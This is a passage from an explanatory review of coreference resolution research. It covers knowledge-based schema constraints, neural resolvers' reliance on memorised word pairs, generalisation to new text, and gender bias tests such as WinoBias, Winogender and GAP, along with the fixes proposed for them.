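if s(u,v) ≥ α × s(w,v), then y(u,v) ≥ y(w,v)

Here *u* and *w* are rival candidates for the pronoun *v*, *s* is a schema score, and *α* is a threshold. A second version adds a fixed margin instead of multiplying. The researchers tuned the thresholds on development data. A higher threshold gives fewer but more reliable constraints. The program adds the inequality only if all the relevant scores support it.

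Suppose, with invented numbers, that the learned score is 0.6 for linking "it" to the bird and 0.4 for the limb. Without schemas, the resolver picks the bird. Now suppose that "limb bends" occurs 150 times in the text collection and "bird bends" 5 times. The logarithms are 5.0 and 1.6. With a threshold of 2, the limb needs a score of at least 3.2, which it has, so the program adds y(limb, it) ≥ y(bird, it). Four outcomes are possible:

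| Link to bird | Link to limb | Sum | Allowed? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | Yes |
| 1 | 0 | 0.6 | No, the schema rules it out |
| 0 | 1 | 0.4 | Yes |
| 1 | 1 | 1.0 | No, a mention has at most one antecedent |

The best allowed outcome links "it" to the limb. If "sang" replaced "bent", the counts would presumably favor the bird, and the answer would change.

The inequality also holds when both links are 0, so a schema can block or redirect a link but can't force one. This form of knowledge therefore avoids much of the trouble Durrett and Klein had with false links.

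Other constraints connect pronouns to each other. In "he asked him", the two pronouns can't refer to the same person, because the second would then be "himself". Resolving one can therefore help resolve the other.

### Better on hard pronouns, no better on OntoNotes

Peng and colleagues compared several versions of their resolver with the one they had started from, the Illinois system. They ran the two on OntoNotes with the true mentions supplied, which is why the CoNLL scores are well above the 60 or so of the previous section:

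| Resolver | Hard pronouns, % right | OntoNotes, CoNLL score |
|---|---|---|
| Illinois, with its own constraints | 53.26 | 77.05 |
| Schema scores as features | 71.81 | – |
| Schema scores as constraints | 74.93 | – |
| Both | 76.41 | 76.76 |

Constraints worked better than features. Because adding them did not change the learning method, the gain of over 21 points is good evidence that knowledge was what the Illinois system lacked. The 3.4-point lead over Rahman and Ng's 73.1% is less certain. Peng and colleagues tested on 674 sentences and Rahman and Ng on a different set of 564, and a gap that small between samples of that size could easily be chance.

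Adding the knowledge lowered the score by 0.3 points on OntoNotes and from 79.42 to 78.97 on ACE, an older coreference corpus. The researchers attributed the lack of improvement to the rarity of hard pronouns in these corpora and concluded that the schemas did not hurt the resolution of ordinary mentions.

A later experiment from the same line of work, described in *Two Discourse Driven Language Models for Semantics* (2016), did slightly better. It used models that had learned from about 1.8 million *New York Times* articles which events tend to follow one another. Adding their predictions to the Illinois resolver raised its OntoNotes score from 63.03 to 63.46, this time without the true mentions. That passed the best published result, 63.39, but the gain was less than half a point.

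### Missing knowledge or missing incentive?

Resolvers of the time may have failed on these pronouns because they lacked the necessary knowledge, or because OntoNotes hardly rewarded learning it. An experiment by Rahman and Ng helps to separate the two explanations. They trained a ranker on the hard sentences themselves, using 39 standard coreference features and none of their knowledge sources. Every training example rewarded resolving a hard pronoun, but the ranker scored 50.3%, which is chance, so training on hard pronouns was not enough with those features.

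Kocijan and colleagues report similar evidence from a 2019 program by Sharma. It solved 240 of 285 Winograd sentences when a person supplied the background knowledge and a formal version of each sentence, but only 120 when an automatic parser and a search engine replaced the person. The program reasoned well enough to solve most of the sentences, and the difficulty was in supplying it with the right facts. Some of the drop came from parsing, however, so missing knowledge does not explain all of it.

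Researchers' incentives better explain why ordinary resolvers didn't use knowledge once it was available. By 2015, a published method could raise accuracy on hard pronouns by more than 20 points, but a team judging its work by the CoNLL score would have seen a small loss and left the method out. Rahman and Ng had already suggested that researchers ignored these pronouns because standard corpora contain few of them. According to Porada, tests in the style of the Winograd Schema Challenge became a line of research parallel to the standard coreference benchmarks.

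The weak point in this account is that neither Rahman and Ng nor Peng and colleagues counted the hard pronouns in OntoNotes. The schemas may also have failed there because knowledge that works in DPR's short sentences doesn't transfer to news reports. DPR's sentences have two clauses joined by a connective, while a pronoun in a news report can be several sentences away from its antecedent, with other people mentioned in between. Testing these explanations would require measuring accuracy on only the ambiguous pronouns in OntoNotes, which the CoNLL score doesn't do.

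Results on the strict schemas are also a reason not to read too much into the scores on DPR. Kocijan and colleagues credit a 2018 system with the first result above chance on the main 273 sentences of the Winograd collection. It searched for relevant knowledge and applied rules to it, and it got 57.1% right, far below the 76% that Peng and colleagues had reached on DPR, the looser test. The systems differ, so the gap doesn't show how much of the earlier success came from word association, but Rahman and Ng's results with Google counts suggest that a good part of it did.

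## Neural resolvers and memorised word pairs, 2016–2019

While Peng and colleagues were adding knowledge about events, other groups raised the CoNLL score with neural networks. The best single resolver scored about 60 on the OntoNotes test documents in 2013 and 67 in 2017. But when Moosavi and Strube compared neural and older resolvers on Wikipedia articles in *Lexical Features in Coreference Resolution* (2017), the Stanford rules of 2011 did nearly as well as the best resolver. They concluded that the neural system was strongly biased towards words it had seen in training, and that this bias raises scores on OntoNotes because the test documents repeat many names and nouns from the training documents.

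### From words to vectors

Durrett and Klein's model treats "fire" and "blaze" as separate symbols, so a weight for one has no effect on the other. A neural resolver represents each word as a word vector, a list of a few hundred numbers. These vectors are computed beforehand from a large amount of ordinary text, so that words that appear in similar contexts have similar vectors. What the resolver learns about "fire" then applies in part to "blaze".

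Clark and Manning's 2016 resolver, deep-coref, used vectors for the words in and around each mention, and averages of the word vectors over the sentence and the whole document. Its few other features were mainly string match, distance, speaker, and the type and length of each mention. Like most earlier systems, it needed a separate program to propose the mentions, and in training that program missed more than 9% of the annotated ones.

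*End-to-end Neural Coreference Resolution* (Lee, He and colleagues, 2017) removed the need for a separate program to find mentions. (Kenton Lee of the University of Washington is not the Lee of the Stanford rules.) The paper's model learns to find mentions and link them at the same time, using only the annotated clusters.

### How the end-to-end model scores a link

The model treats every run of consecutive words, or *span*, as a possible mention. A document of T words has T(T+1)/2 spans, or about 103,000 for the average training document of 454 words. Limiting spans to ten words leaves about 4,500. The model scores how much each of these looks like a mention and keeps the highest-scoring ones, at a rate of 0.4 spans per word in the document, or about 180. On the development documents, the spans it kept included 92.7% of the annotated mentions.

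Each span gets a vector with three kinds of content:

- **Its first and last words in context.** A network called a bidirectional LSTM reads the sentence in both directions, so the vector for a word also reflects the words around it.
- **Its head.** The model takes a weighted average of the plain word vectors in the span and learns the weights itself. In "the new president of France", most of the weight should fall on "president". Depending on the length of the span, the word with the most weight was the grammatical head 68% to 93% of the time.
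- **Its length.**

For a span *i* and an earlier span *j*, the score of a link is

s(i, j) = m(i) + m(j) + a(i, j)

where *m* scores a span as a mention and *a* scores *j* as the antecedent of *i*. Small neural networks compute both from the span vectors. The option "no antecedent" always scores exactly 0. The model therefore makes a link only if at least one candidate has a positive total. If all the totals are negative, the span either starts a new cluster or isn't a mention at all.

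Here is how the model might handle "she" in "Emma thanked Anna because she had helped", with invented scores:

| Option | m("she") | m(candidate) | a | Total | exp(total) | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anna | 1.0 | 0.8 | 0.7 | 2.5 | 12.2 | 0.61 |
| Emma | 1.0 | 0.8 | 0.1 | 1.9 | 6.7 | 0.34 |
| No antecedent | – | – | – | 0 | 1.0 | 0.05 |

The last two columns use the same formula as Durrett and Klein's model. As in that model, training raises the summed probability of all the correct antecedents, so if there are two, probabilities of 0.5 and 0.3 are as good as 0.7 and 0.1. Lee and colleagues also tried penalties like the ones Durrett and Klein used against missed links, but training without them worked best.

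Fixing the "no antecedent" score at zero also helps the model learn what a mention is. Training raises the scores only of spans in annotated clusters, so the same signal trains both the mention score and the antecedent score.

A single model scored 67.2 on the OntoNotes test documents, and five models averaged together scored 68.8. The best earlier system, by Clark and Manning, had reached 65.7.

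### Where the surface cues enter

The model gets word identity from the span vectors, most directly from the part that represents the head, which it builds from plain word vectors. The antecedent score also uses the element-wise product of the two span vectors, which shows where they are similar and can serve the same purpose as a head-match feature. The model has no features for gender or grammatical number, so it has to infer them from the words.

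Distance and speaker enter as separate features of each pair of spans. The model sorts distances into nine ranges, from 1 to "64 or more", and learns a short vector for each. Another feature records whether the two spans have the same speaker. Lee and colleagues removed one component at a time and scored the model on the development documents, where the full version got 67.7:

| Component removed | Change in CoNLL score |
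|---|---|
| Distance between spans and span length | −3.8 |
| The larger set of word vectors (GloVe) | −2.4 |
| Speaker and genre | −1.4 |
| Learned head weights | −1.3 |
| Vectors built from the letters of each word | −0.9 |
| The smaller set of word vectors | −0.8 |

Removing distance and length, two properties that require no understanding of the text, reduced performance the most. The experiment doesn't separate their effects, so the share of the drop due to distance is unknown.

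In the sentences about Emma and Anna, Durrett and Klein's older model used only one word on each side of "she". The LSTM reads the whole sentence, so its vector for "she" can reflect "helped" in one version and "grateful" in the other, and the model can answer the two differently. But it has to learn the connection between thanking and gratitude from OntoNotes, which contains little evidence of it.

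Lee and colleagues wrote that their model "does little in the uphill battle" of resolving mentions that require world knowledge. In one of their examples, some ships carry smoke floats that they can toss out so that a man overboard can signal and "let the rescuer locate them". The model linked "them" to the ships, probably because both are plural, but a reader knows that the rescuer is looking for the man in the water. Lee and colleagues thought a model would need either outside knowledge with more complex inference or a vastly larger training corpus to get this right.

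Word vectors also caused a new kind of error. They helped the model link "a fire in a Bangladeshi garment factory" to "the blaze", but the model also linked "the flight attendants" to "the pilots", whose vectors are probably close because the words appear in similar texts. Similar vectors show that two words are related, but related phrases can refer to different people.

A later experiment by Moosavi and Strube suggests that the end-to-end model was not much better than its predecessor, deep-coref, at choosing antecedents, and that its lead came from finding more of the mentions. When they limited it to the mentions that deep-coref's program also found, its development score fell from 67.36 to 65.81, slightly below deep-coref's 66.09.

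### From OntoNotes to Wikipedia

Moosavi (2018), in *Robustness in Coreference Resolution*, gives an example of a strong resolver failing on easy text. A speaker doesn't want to buy a brown table and adds, "It is very big for the living room." The two candidates for "it" are the speaker and the table, and only the table is an object. The end-to-end model found no link. The same model had correctly linked "the country" to El Salvador and "the guerrillas" to "the country's leftist rebels" in a news story from OntoNotes.

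For a wider comparison, Moosavi and Strube used WikiCoref, a set of 30 English Wikipedia articles with coreference annotation. Ghaddar and Langlais, in *WikiCoref*, write that their annotation scheme follows that of OntoNotes "with a few disparities". All the trained resolvers in this table learned from OntoNotes alone:

| Resolver | OntoNotes test | WikiCoref |
|---|---|---|
| Stanford rules (2011) | 55.60 | 51.77 |
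| Durrett and Klein (2013) | 61.24 | 51.01 |
| cort, a learned model with many features (2015) | 63.37 | 49.94 |
| deep-coref (2016) | 65.60 | 53.14 |
| End-to-end, single model (2017) | 67.27 | 51.17 |

Some OntoNotes figures differ by about a point from those that Durrett and Klein published, so only the gaps within the table are comparable. Deep-coref's lead over the rule-based system shrinks from 10.0 points to 1.4. The end-to-end model, which scores highest on OntoNotes, falls below the rule-based system.

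Deep-coref beat the rule-based system by 1.4 points only because Moosavi and Strube had added WikiCoref's words to its dictionary, which gave it pretrained vectors for them. Without this step, words missing from OntoNotes started with random vectors, and deep-coref scored 51.01, below the rule-based system.

Thirty articles are a small sample, and differences in annotation may account for part of the drop. *Efficient and Interpretable Neural Models for Entity Tracking* (2022), a thesis that tested resolvers across eight datasets, found that such differences make transfer look harder than it is. But the rule-based system lost only 3.8 points under the same differences, while deep-coref lost 12.5. A trained system might have learned the habits of the annotators who labelled its training data, which would lower its score more than the rule-based system's, so the comparison can't show how much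 of the loss comes from unfamiliar words.

The weakness had practical consequences. Moosavi noted that programs for tasks such as summarization and question answering either used simple rule-based resolvers or gained little from better ones. Chai's 2024 thesis, *The Generalization Ability of Coreference Resolution Systems*, found that a rule-based resolver helped a question-answering system more consistently than a neural one, although the neural one scored far higher on coreference datasets.

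### Holding out one genre

A second experiment kept the annotation rules fixed. Moosavi and Strube removed one genre of OntoNotes from the training and development data, trained the resolvers on the rest, and tested them on the removed genre. The first paper reported results for the Bible and weblogs, and Moosavi's thesis covered all seven genres.

The thesis also measured overlap, the share of names and noun phrases in the test clusters that appear word for word in training clusters. The table gives this share with and without the tested genre in the training data, followed by the CoNLL scores:

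| Genre | Overlap, genre in | Overlap, genre out | deep-coref, genre in | deep-coref, genre out | Stanford rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bible | 77% | 35% | 75.61 | 66.06 | 65.01 |
| Telephone conversations | 55% | 51% | 68.49 | 61.24 | 57.83 |
| Newswire | 47% | 32% | 61.54 | 56.90 | 51.39 |
| Weblogs | 45% | 43% | 61.46 | 57.17 | 53.80 |
| Broadcast news | 54% | 40% | 65.27 | 61.12 | 55.02 |
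| Magazines | 42% | 34% | 70.36 | 67.28 | 56.44 |
| Broadcast conversations | 52% | 47% | 60.38 | 58.23 | 52.11 |

The Bible results fit the memorisation account best. The same people and places recur throughout the text, and when deep-coref could no longer learn them in advance, it lost 9.55 points and nearly all its lead over the rules. Averaged over the seven genres, its lead fell from 10.2 points to 5.2, so it kept about half its advantage when the genre changed, a much better result than on WikiCoref.

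Overlap doesn't explain all of the losses. Telephone conversations had the second-largest drop, 7.25 points, although removing them from training hardly changed the overlap. They contain many pronouns, which the overlap figures leave out, and deep-coref may have learned from them how "I" and "you" work in a two-person conversation. When a genre was missing, deep-coref also had less text to learn from, and the researchers trained it for only half as long to limit overfitting.

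Another comparison does suggest that word features contribute to the loss. In the thesis, Moosavi tested a version of cort with every word feature removed. It lost 1.3 points on average when a genre was missing from the training data, against 5.0 for deep-coref, and it scored slightly higher on newswire, 57.57 to 56.90. It still lost 5.2 points on the Bible, so a resolver can adapt to a genre without memorising its words.

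### Memorised pairs of words

To see what deep-coref was relying on, Moosavi and Strube checked whether the head words of each link it made on the development documents also occurred as a pair in the training data. By their counts, about nine in ten of the 12,635 links joined such a pair. Links between two pronouns contribute a lot to this figure, since any large corpus contains "he" followed by "he", but the share was still 80% for links between two names and 93% for links between two common nouns.

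The hardest links between common nouns are those without a matching head word, such as "one man in Moorhead Minnesota" and "the driver". Deep-coref made 49 such links. In 44 of them, the pair of head words had appeared in the training data, and the other 5 were all wrong. But five is a small sample, and a resolver that got a quarter of such links right would still get all five wrong about 24% of the time.

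A bigger difficulty comes from a check that Moosavi and Strube ran on the Stanford rules. The rules never trained on OntoNotes, so they can't have memorised it, yet their links also joined mostly pairs from the training data. The thesis gives the figures:

| Antecedent and later mention | deep-coref: links | Pair in training data | Stanford rules: links | Pair in training data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
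| Name, then name | 3,221 | 80% | 3,655 | 80% |
| Noun, then noun | 1,673 | 93% | 2,131 | 90% |
| Name, then pronoun | 1,200 | 77% | 1,351 | 79% |
| Noun, then pronoun | 1,315 | 95% | 2,141 | 94% |
| Name, then noun | 261 | 85% | 323 | 51% |
| Noun, then name | 69 | 75% | 139 | 59% |

The two systems have almost identical results in the first four rows. The high overlap in those rows reflects how repetitive the corpus is, and any resolver that makes sensible links would show it. Moosavi and Strube made the same point about the corpus, writing that its official split makes it hard to judge how a resolver handles unseen mentions.

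The systems do differ in the last two rows, which contain links such as "Haiti" and "his country", where the words don't match and a reader has to know that Haiti is a country. For a name followed by a noun, 85% of deep-coref's links joined a familiar pair, compared with 51% of the rule-based system's links.

The links that deep-coref missed support the same reading. It got 150 links of this type right and missed 418, and 51% of the missed pairs were in the training data. By these figures, it found roughly 37% of the true links whose head words it had seen together and 10% of the others. Familiar pairs may also be easier for other reasons, since a common pair such as a country's name and "country" is less ambiguous than a rare one. Still, the gap is large, and it appears in links that require knowledge of the words.

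The evidence for memorisation is good for links between names and nouns, but weak for the overall figure of nine in ten. Memorising also isn't always a mistake, since a resolver that learned from a training document that Haiti is a country has learned a fact. The problem is that memorised facts cover only what appears in the training data. Deep-coref made 31 links between names or nouns in which one head word was "country", and all of them joined "country" to a mention from the training data, so it is hard to say what it would do with a country that OntoNotes never mentions.

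Memorising word pairs doesn't help a model resolve ambiguous pronouns. If "Anna" was followed by "she" more often than "Emma" was, a model relying on memorised pairs would favour Anna whether the sentence about thanking ended in "helped" or "grateful".

Named-entity recognition, the task of finding names in text, has the same problem. *Contextualized Embeddings in Named-Entity Recognition* (2020) reports a large overlap between training and test names in the standard English datasets, including OntoNotes. For coreference, Chai, Zhao and colleagues (2020) rebuilt the CoNLL data so that far fewer mentions appeared in both the training and test sets. Published resolvers then failed to link mentions after small changes in wording or spelling.

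### Selecting linguistic features

Giving a resolver more general information can make it depend less on particular words. In *Using Linguistic Features to Improve the Generalization Capability of Neural Coreference Resolvers*, Moosavi and Strube (2017) first added many features to deep-coref, including gender, number, grammatical role, part of speech and whether two mentions agree. The score rose from 66.09 to 66.17 on the development documents and from 52.90 to 53.40 on WikiCoref.

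They suspected that most values of these features were noise. A part-of-speech feature has dozens of values, and few of them help resolve coreference. Some values also matter only in combination. For example, knowing that a candidate is a subject is of little use without also knowing that the later mention is a pronoun and that the two agree.

So they searched the training data, more than 33 million pairs of mentions, for informative combinations of up to five values. A combination had to pass four tests:

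1. It occurred in true links for at least 20 different later mentions, which rules out quirks of a single document.
2. Its association with coreference was statistically significant.
3. It predicted coreference significantly better than any smaller combination inside it.
4. At least 60% of the pairs that contained it were coreferent.

Suppose the combination "the later mention is a pronoun, and the candidate is the nearest subject that agrees with it" occurs in 1,000 pairs, of which 650 are coreferent. Its 65% share of coreferent pairs passes the fourth test. If adding "and the candidate is a person" left the share at about 65%, the longer combination would fail the third test, and the search would drop it.

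Moosavi and Strube then gave deep-coref the individual values that appeared in successful combinations, about 190 in all, and left the network to combine them. They also removed the vectors that averaged over many words, because they thought these encouraged memorisation.

The OntoNotes test score rose by one point, from 65.39 to 66.38. On WikiCoref it rose from 52.52 to 55.30. That matched a resolver that Ghaddar and Langlais had designed for Wikipedia, which used the articles' own links and a database of facts and scored 55.11. When weblogs were missing from the training data, the score on them rose from 57.17 to 61.52, close to the 61.97 that the improved model reached with weblogs included. (The baseline for weblogs was a slightly different version of deep-coref, so a little of that gain may have another source.)

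The repair raised the score on the held-out Bible from 66.06 to 68.14, still about eight points below the score when the Bible was included in training. It did not improve the score on magazines.

According to Moosavi, about 98% of the informative feature combinations for pronouns included at least one of three features: the nearest antecedent that agrees in gender, number and animacy, the nearest subject that agrees, and the nearest object that agrees. The repair made the resolver less dependent on specific words by making better use of agreement, distance and grammatical position. These cues are the same in the two sentences about Emma and Anna, so the repair can't help resolve their pronouns.

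Moosavi and colleagues also tried adding the kind of knowledge needed for "The Titanic hit an iceberg. It sank quickly", where "It" must refer to the ship because ships sink and icebergs don't. They built a model of which nouns go with which verbs and gave its output to a neural resolver as features. As with Peng and colleagues' schemas, this did not significantly improve results on ordinary documents.

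### Training for unseen names

In *Improving Generalization in Coreference Resolution via Adversarial Training*, Subramanian and Roth (2019) found that about 34% of the person and place names that head mentions in the OntoNotes test clusters also head mentions in the training clusters. To measure the effect of this overlap, they made a copy of the test documents, replacing names with ones that never occur in training.

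They gave all the mentions of a person the same new surname, drawn from a list in the 1990 US census, and replaced any first name with one of the same likely gender. Judy Muller, for example, became Sallie Kousonsavath. They also replaced the names of cities with those of other cities and the names of counties with those of other counties, but kept the names of countries and organisations. The rest of the text, including the pronouns, stayed the same, so the correct clusters did too.

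They tested the 2018 successor to the end-to-end model. According to *Word-Level Coreference Resolution* (2021), this model adds a quick first score to narrow down the candidates and updates each span's vector with information from its likely antecedents. It scored 72.96 on the original test documents and 71.84 with the new names. In one case, it correctly linked "he" to Dirk Van Dongen but linked "he" to someone else when the name was changed to Vendemiaire Van Korewdit.

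The drop of 1.1 points is small compared with the losses on WikiCoref, so familiar names of people and places can explain only a little of the poorer performance on new text, at least for this newer model. The experiment understates the role of memorisation because it left common nouns, countries and organisations unchanged. On the other hand, some of the drop may come from odd replacements, such as an analyst "in Chicago" who ended up "in Machete".

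The repair was adversarial training, which makes the model practise on slightly distorted versions of its own input. During training, the procedure computes the direction in which a small change to each span vector would increase the model's error most. It moves the vector one unit in that direction and computes the error again. The model then learns to reduce a weighted sum of the two errors:

total error = 0.6 × error on the original vectors + 0.4 × error on the distorted vectors

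A model that relies on the exact vector of one name will do badly when that vector is distorted. To keep the total error low, it has to give the same answer across a neighborhood of similar vectors, and an unfamiliar name's vector is more likely to fall inside one. Subramanian and Roth distorted the vector for the whole span. They also tried distorting the vectors for individual letters at the input, but this was less effective.

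| | Original test documents | New names |
|---|---|---|
| 2018 model | 72.96 | 71.84 |
| With adversarial training | 73.23 | 72.32 |

The retrained model scored higher on both versions, but changing the names still lowered its score by 0.91 points, compared with 1.12 before. Adversarial training removed about a fifth of the loss. The gains are also small enough to raise doubts, and the paper gives its threshold for a significant difference as p < 0.21, which is either a misprint or much looser than the usual 0.05.

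The result on GAP is firmer. GAP is a set of Wikipedia excerpts in which a pronoun may refer to either, both or neither of two names. The F1 score rose from 73.3 to 74.7, which is significant at the usual level. GAP differs from OntoNotes in both its source and its ambiguous pronouns, so the model may have improved by coping better with unfamiliar text, without learning to tell two people of the same gender apart.

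## Gender as a cue, and the tests that balanced it, 2018

GAP was one of three tests from 2018 that examined how resolvers use gender. The other two, WinoBias and Winogender, use sentences about people identified only by their jobs. The pronoun's gender should not affect the answer in these sentences, but it had a large effect on resolvers built for OntoNotes. Swapping genders in the training text removed nearly all of that effect without changing the average score. GAP uses real text, balanced for gender and name order. On GAP, a rule based only on grammar outscored the best OntoNotes resolver.

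### Where a resolver gets a word's gender

"She" is feminine, but English grammar gives "doctor" no gender, so a resolver has to learn one from text. One source is the table of likely genders that the CoNLL organisers supplied. Bergsma and Lin compiled it in 2006 by counting how often each noun was masculine, feminine, neutral or plural in 85 gigabytes of web news. Rudinger, Naradowsky and colleagues (2018) point out in *Gender Bias in Coreference Resolution* that only 9.2% of the table's mentions of "doctor" are female. A program that labels nouns from this table will treat "doctor" as masculine and avoid linking it to "she".

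Word vectors are the other source of gender bias. According to Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2018), in *Gender Bias in Coreference Resolution: Evaluation and Debiasing Methods*, the vector for "programmer" tends to be closer to "man" than to "woman". A neural resolver learns from the training documents which vectors go with "she", and it probably extends the pattern to occupations with similar vectors.

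OntoNotes does little to correct either source. Webster and colleagues report that feminine pronouns make up less than 20% of the gendered pronouns in its training documents and less than 25% in its test documents. Zhao and colleagues found that mentions of men were more than twice as likely as mentions of women to contain a job title. If both proportions hold, men with job titles outnumber such women by about eight to one.

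### WinoBias and Winogender

WinoBias has 3,160 sentences built around 40 occupations. One of them is "The physician hired the secretary because she was overwhelmed with clients", and its paired sentence has "he" in place of "she". The answer is the physician in both, because a person with too many clients hires help. In the US labour statistics that Zhao and colleagues used, 38% of physicians and 95% of secretaries are women. The sentence with "he" is *pro-stereotypical*, meaning that the pronoun matches the gender of most people in the correct occupation. The sentence with "she" is *anti-stereotypical*. A resolver that relied on the situation alone would do equally well on both.

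Sentences of this type need knowledge. In a second type, grammar gives the answer. If a secretary called the physician "and told him about a new patient", "him" can't be the secretary. The researchers tested three resolvers and scored them by F1:

| Resolver | Knowledge needed: pro | anti | gap | Grammar is enough: pro | anti | gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stanford rules | 72.0 | 37.5 | 34.5 | 47.8 | 26.6 | 21.2 |
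| Durrett and Klein | 62.9 | 58.3 | 4.6 | 68.5 | 57.8 | 10.7 |
| End-to-end | 74.9 | 47.7 | 27.2 | 88.6 | 77.3 | 11.3 |

The end-to-end model had the best OntoNotes score of the three, but its gap on the knowledge sentences was about six times that of Durrett and Klein's model. The older model's small gap is not very reliable, though, because it was 10.6 on the half of WinoBias that the researchers used for development.

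Winogender, by Rudinger and colleagues, has 720 sentences, each pairing one of 60 occupations with another person, such as a passenger or "someone". In one sentence, a paramedic performs CPR on a passenger "even though she knew it was too late", so "she" is the paramedic. The other sentence in the pair ends "even though she was already dead", so "she" is the passenger. The 720 include versions of each sentence with "she", "he" and "they". The researchers asked ten people who the pronoun in each sentence referred to, and the majority gave the intended answer for 718 of the 720.

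Rudinger and colleagues counted how often a resolver changed its answer when "he" became "she". They also separated out the sentences in which an occupation's usual gender points to the wrong person, which correspond roughly to the anti-stereotypical condition. The accuracies here are averages over "he" and "she":

| Resolver | Answer changes with gender | Links "he" to the occupation | Links "she" to the occupation | Accuracy, usual gender helps | Accuracy, usual gender misleads |
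|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stanford rules | 68% | 72% | 29% | 45.0% | 23.8% |
| Durrett and Klein | 28% | 71% | 63% | 56.3% | 42.9% |
| deep-coref | 13% | 87% | 80% | 50.0% | 41.7% |

Deep-coref chose the occupation at least 80% of the time for either pronoun, although the occupation is the right answer in only half the sentences. This is the main reason its answers stayed the same when the pronoun changed, which makes it look the least biased in the first column. Its overall accuracy was below 50%.

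### Training on text with the genders swapped

To reduce the resolvers' gender bias, Zhao and colleagues made a second copy of the OntoNotes training documents with the genders swapped, and trained on both copies. A program replaced names with placeholders and then swapped gendered words, so that "John went to his house" could become "E1 went to her house". The researchers derived the swapping rules, such as "she" to "he" and "mother" to "father", from crowd workers' rewrites of gendered phrases in the development documents.

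Suppose OntoNotes linked "the doctor" to "he" nine times and to "she" once. Adding a copy of the data with the genders swapped would give ten links of each kind, so the pronoun's gender would no longer help to predict the link. The other cues in the documents would remain.

The researchers also tried word vectors from which an earlier method had removed the gender of neutral words. These are the end-to-end model's results on the development half of WinoBias, for the sentences that need knowledge:

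| Training | OntoNotes | Pro | Anti |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 67.7 | 76.0 | 49.4 |
| Placeholders for names | 66.4 | 73.5 | 51.2 |
| Placeholders and debiased vectors | 66.5 | 67.2 | 59.3 |
| Placeholders and swapped copy | 66.2 | 65.1 | 59.2 |
| All three | 66.3 | 63.9 | 62.8 |

The full set of fixes reduced the gap from 26.6 points to 1.1 and lowered the OntoNotes score by 1.4 points. Replacing names with placeholders caused nearly all of that drop. On the test half, the gap fell from 27.2 points to 2.1, and the OntoNotes score fell from 67.2 to 66.5.

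The model's average score across the two conditions on the test half was 61.3 both before and after the repair, because it lost about as much on the pro-stereotypical sentences as it gained on the anti-stereotypical ones. Removing the gender cue made the model fairer, but the model had no knowledge of hiring and clients to use instead.

Lu, Wu and colleagues (2018), in *Gender Bias in Neural Natural Language Processing*, independently developed a similar repair. They kept the names and did not swap gendered words in any cluster that contained a name, so that "Queen Elizabeth" would not become a king. They measured the difference in the model's link score between "he" and "she" in sentences such as "The doctor ran because he is late", averaged over many occupations. Training on swapped text reduced the difference from 3.00 to 1.03, and adding debiased vectors reduced it to 0.51. With swapped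 text alone, the OntoNotes score rose from 67.2 to 67.4, which supports the view that the placeholders caused the loss in the other experiment. However, each test sentence has only one person in it, so the results don't show whether the model's preference would change its choice between two candidates.

A higher OntoNotes score did not remove the gender bias. *Gender Bias in Contextualized Word Embeddings* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2019) tested the successor to the end-to-end model with ELMo word vectors, which change with the surrounding sentence. This model scored 72.7 on OntoNotes, five points higher than the older model, but 49.5 on the anti-stereotypical knowledge sentences, against the older model's 49.4. The gap between its scores on stereotypical and anti-stereotypical sentences grew to 29.6 points. ELMo's training data was news text with 5.3 million masculine pronouns and 1.6 million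 feminine ones. Retraining the resolver with gender-swapped text cut the gap to 1.0 and the OntoNotes score to 71.0.

Gender bias barely affects scores on OntoNotes. When Zhao and colleagues swapped the genders in the development documents instead of the training documents, the end-to-end model's score fell from 66.4 to 65.9, and Durrett and Klein's from 61.3 to 60.3. Most pronouns in OntoNotes have other cues, so a resolver can strongly associate secretaries with women and still lose a point or less.

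### Data or models?

In *The Knowref Coreference Corpus*, Emami, Trichelair and colleagues (2018) describe a disagreement over the source of the bias, with Zhao and colleagues partly blaming the datasets and Rudinger and colleagues suspecting the models themselves.

The best evidence that the gap comes from data is that the same model had almost no gap when trained on balanced text with balanced vectors, so its design alone doesn't produce one. OntoNotes can't be the only source, though, because the Stanford rule-based system didn't learn its links from it and had the largest gap of all. Across occupations, that system's preferences had a correlation of 0.87 with the gender table, against 0.55 with the actual share of women in each job. The table was built from web news, so this bias also comes from data.

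Rudinger and colleagues use managers as an example of how models exaggerate gender imbalances. In the United States 38.5% of managers were women, yet only 5.18% of the mentions of "manager" in the gender table are female, and none of the three resolvers predicted a female manager. A resolver must give one answer, so a tendency in the text can become a rule in the output. Lu and colleagues found that the end-to-end model's bias grew during training as its error fell. They concluded that the training procedure encourages bias, although a procedure that lowers error by any available means will do this only if gender is a useful cue in the text.

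The two explanations are compatible, since the skew comes from the text and the models exaggerate it. The data matters more to someone building a resolver, because changing it was enough to close the gap.

### How GAP was balanced

WinoBias and Winogender consist of invented sentences. Webster and colleagues wanted real ones, so they searched English Wikipedia for pronouns close to two names of the same gender. The pronoun could come before, between or after the names. The search skipped passages with another suitable candidate in between.

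The extracted passages had nine masculine pronouns for every feminine one. The researchers sampled them so that masculine and feminine pronouns were equally common and the first and second names were correct equally often. They took only a few passages from any one page, and included both pronouns that refer to the page's subject and pronouns that don't. Three people then labelled each passage, and all three agreed on 73% of the passages.

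Passages with feminine pronouns more often contained two names for one person, such as a stage name and a married name. The researchers dropped those passages, then dropped some passages with masculine pronouns to restore the balance. The final set has 4,454 excerpts with two names each, or 8,908 pronoun–name pairs. The pronoun refers to the first name in 1,979 excerpts, to the second in 1,985 and to neither in 490.

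Webster and colleagues ran four resolvers on the development part, including a 2015 system by Clark and Manning and a 2016 neural one by Wiseman and colleagues:

| Resolver | Masculine F1 | Feminine F1 | Overall F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stanford rules | 55.4 | 45.5 | 50.5 |
| Clark and Manning | 58.5 | 51.3 | 55.0 |
| Wiseman and colleagues | 68.4 | 59.9 | 64.2 |
| End-to-end | 67.2 | 62.2 | 64.7 |

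Unfamiliar text doesn't fully explain the low scores, because the end-to-end model scored 63.4 on pronoun-name pairs in the OntoNotes test documents, slightly less than on GAP. It scored 68.9 on the masculine OntoNotes pairs and 51.9 on the feminine ones, although the feminine pairs come from only 104 clusters.

### A rule that looks only at grammar

The researchers also tried simple rules that need no training. The best one uses *parallelism*. If the pronoun is a subject, the rule picks the nearest name that is also a subject, and if the pronoun is a direct object, the nearest name that is also a direct object. Otherwise, it picks the name closest to the pronoun in the sentence's parse tree.

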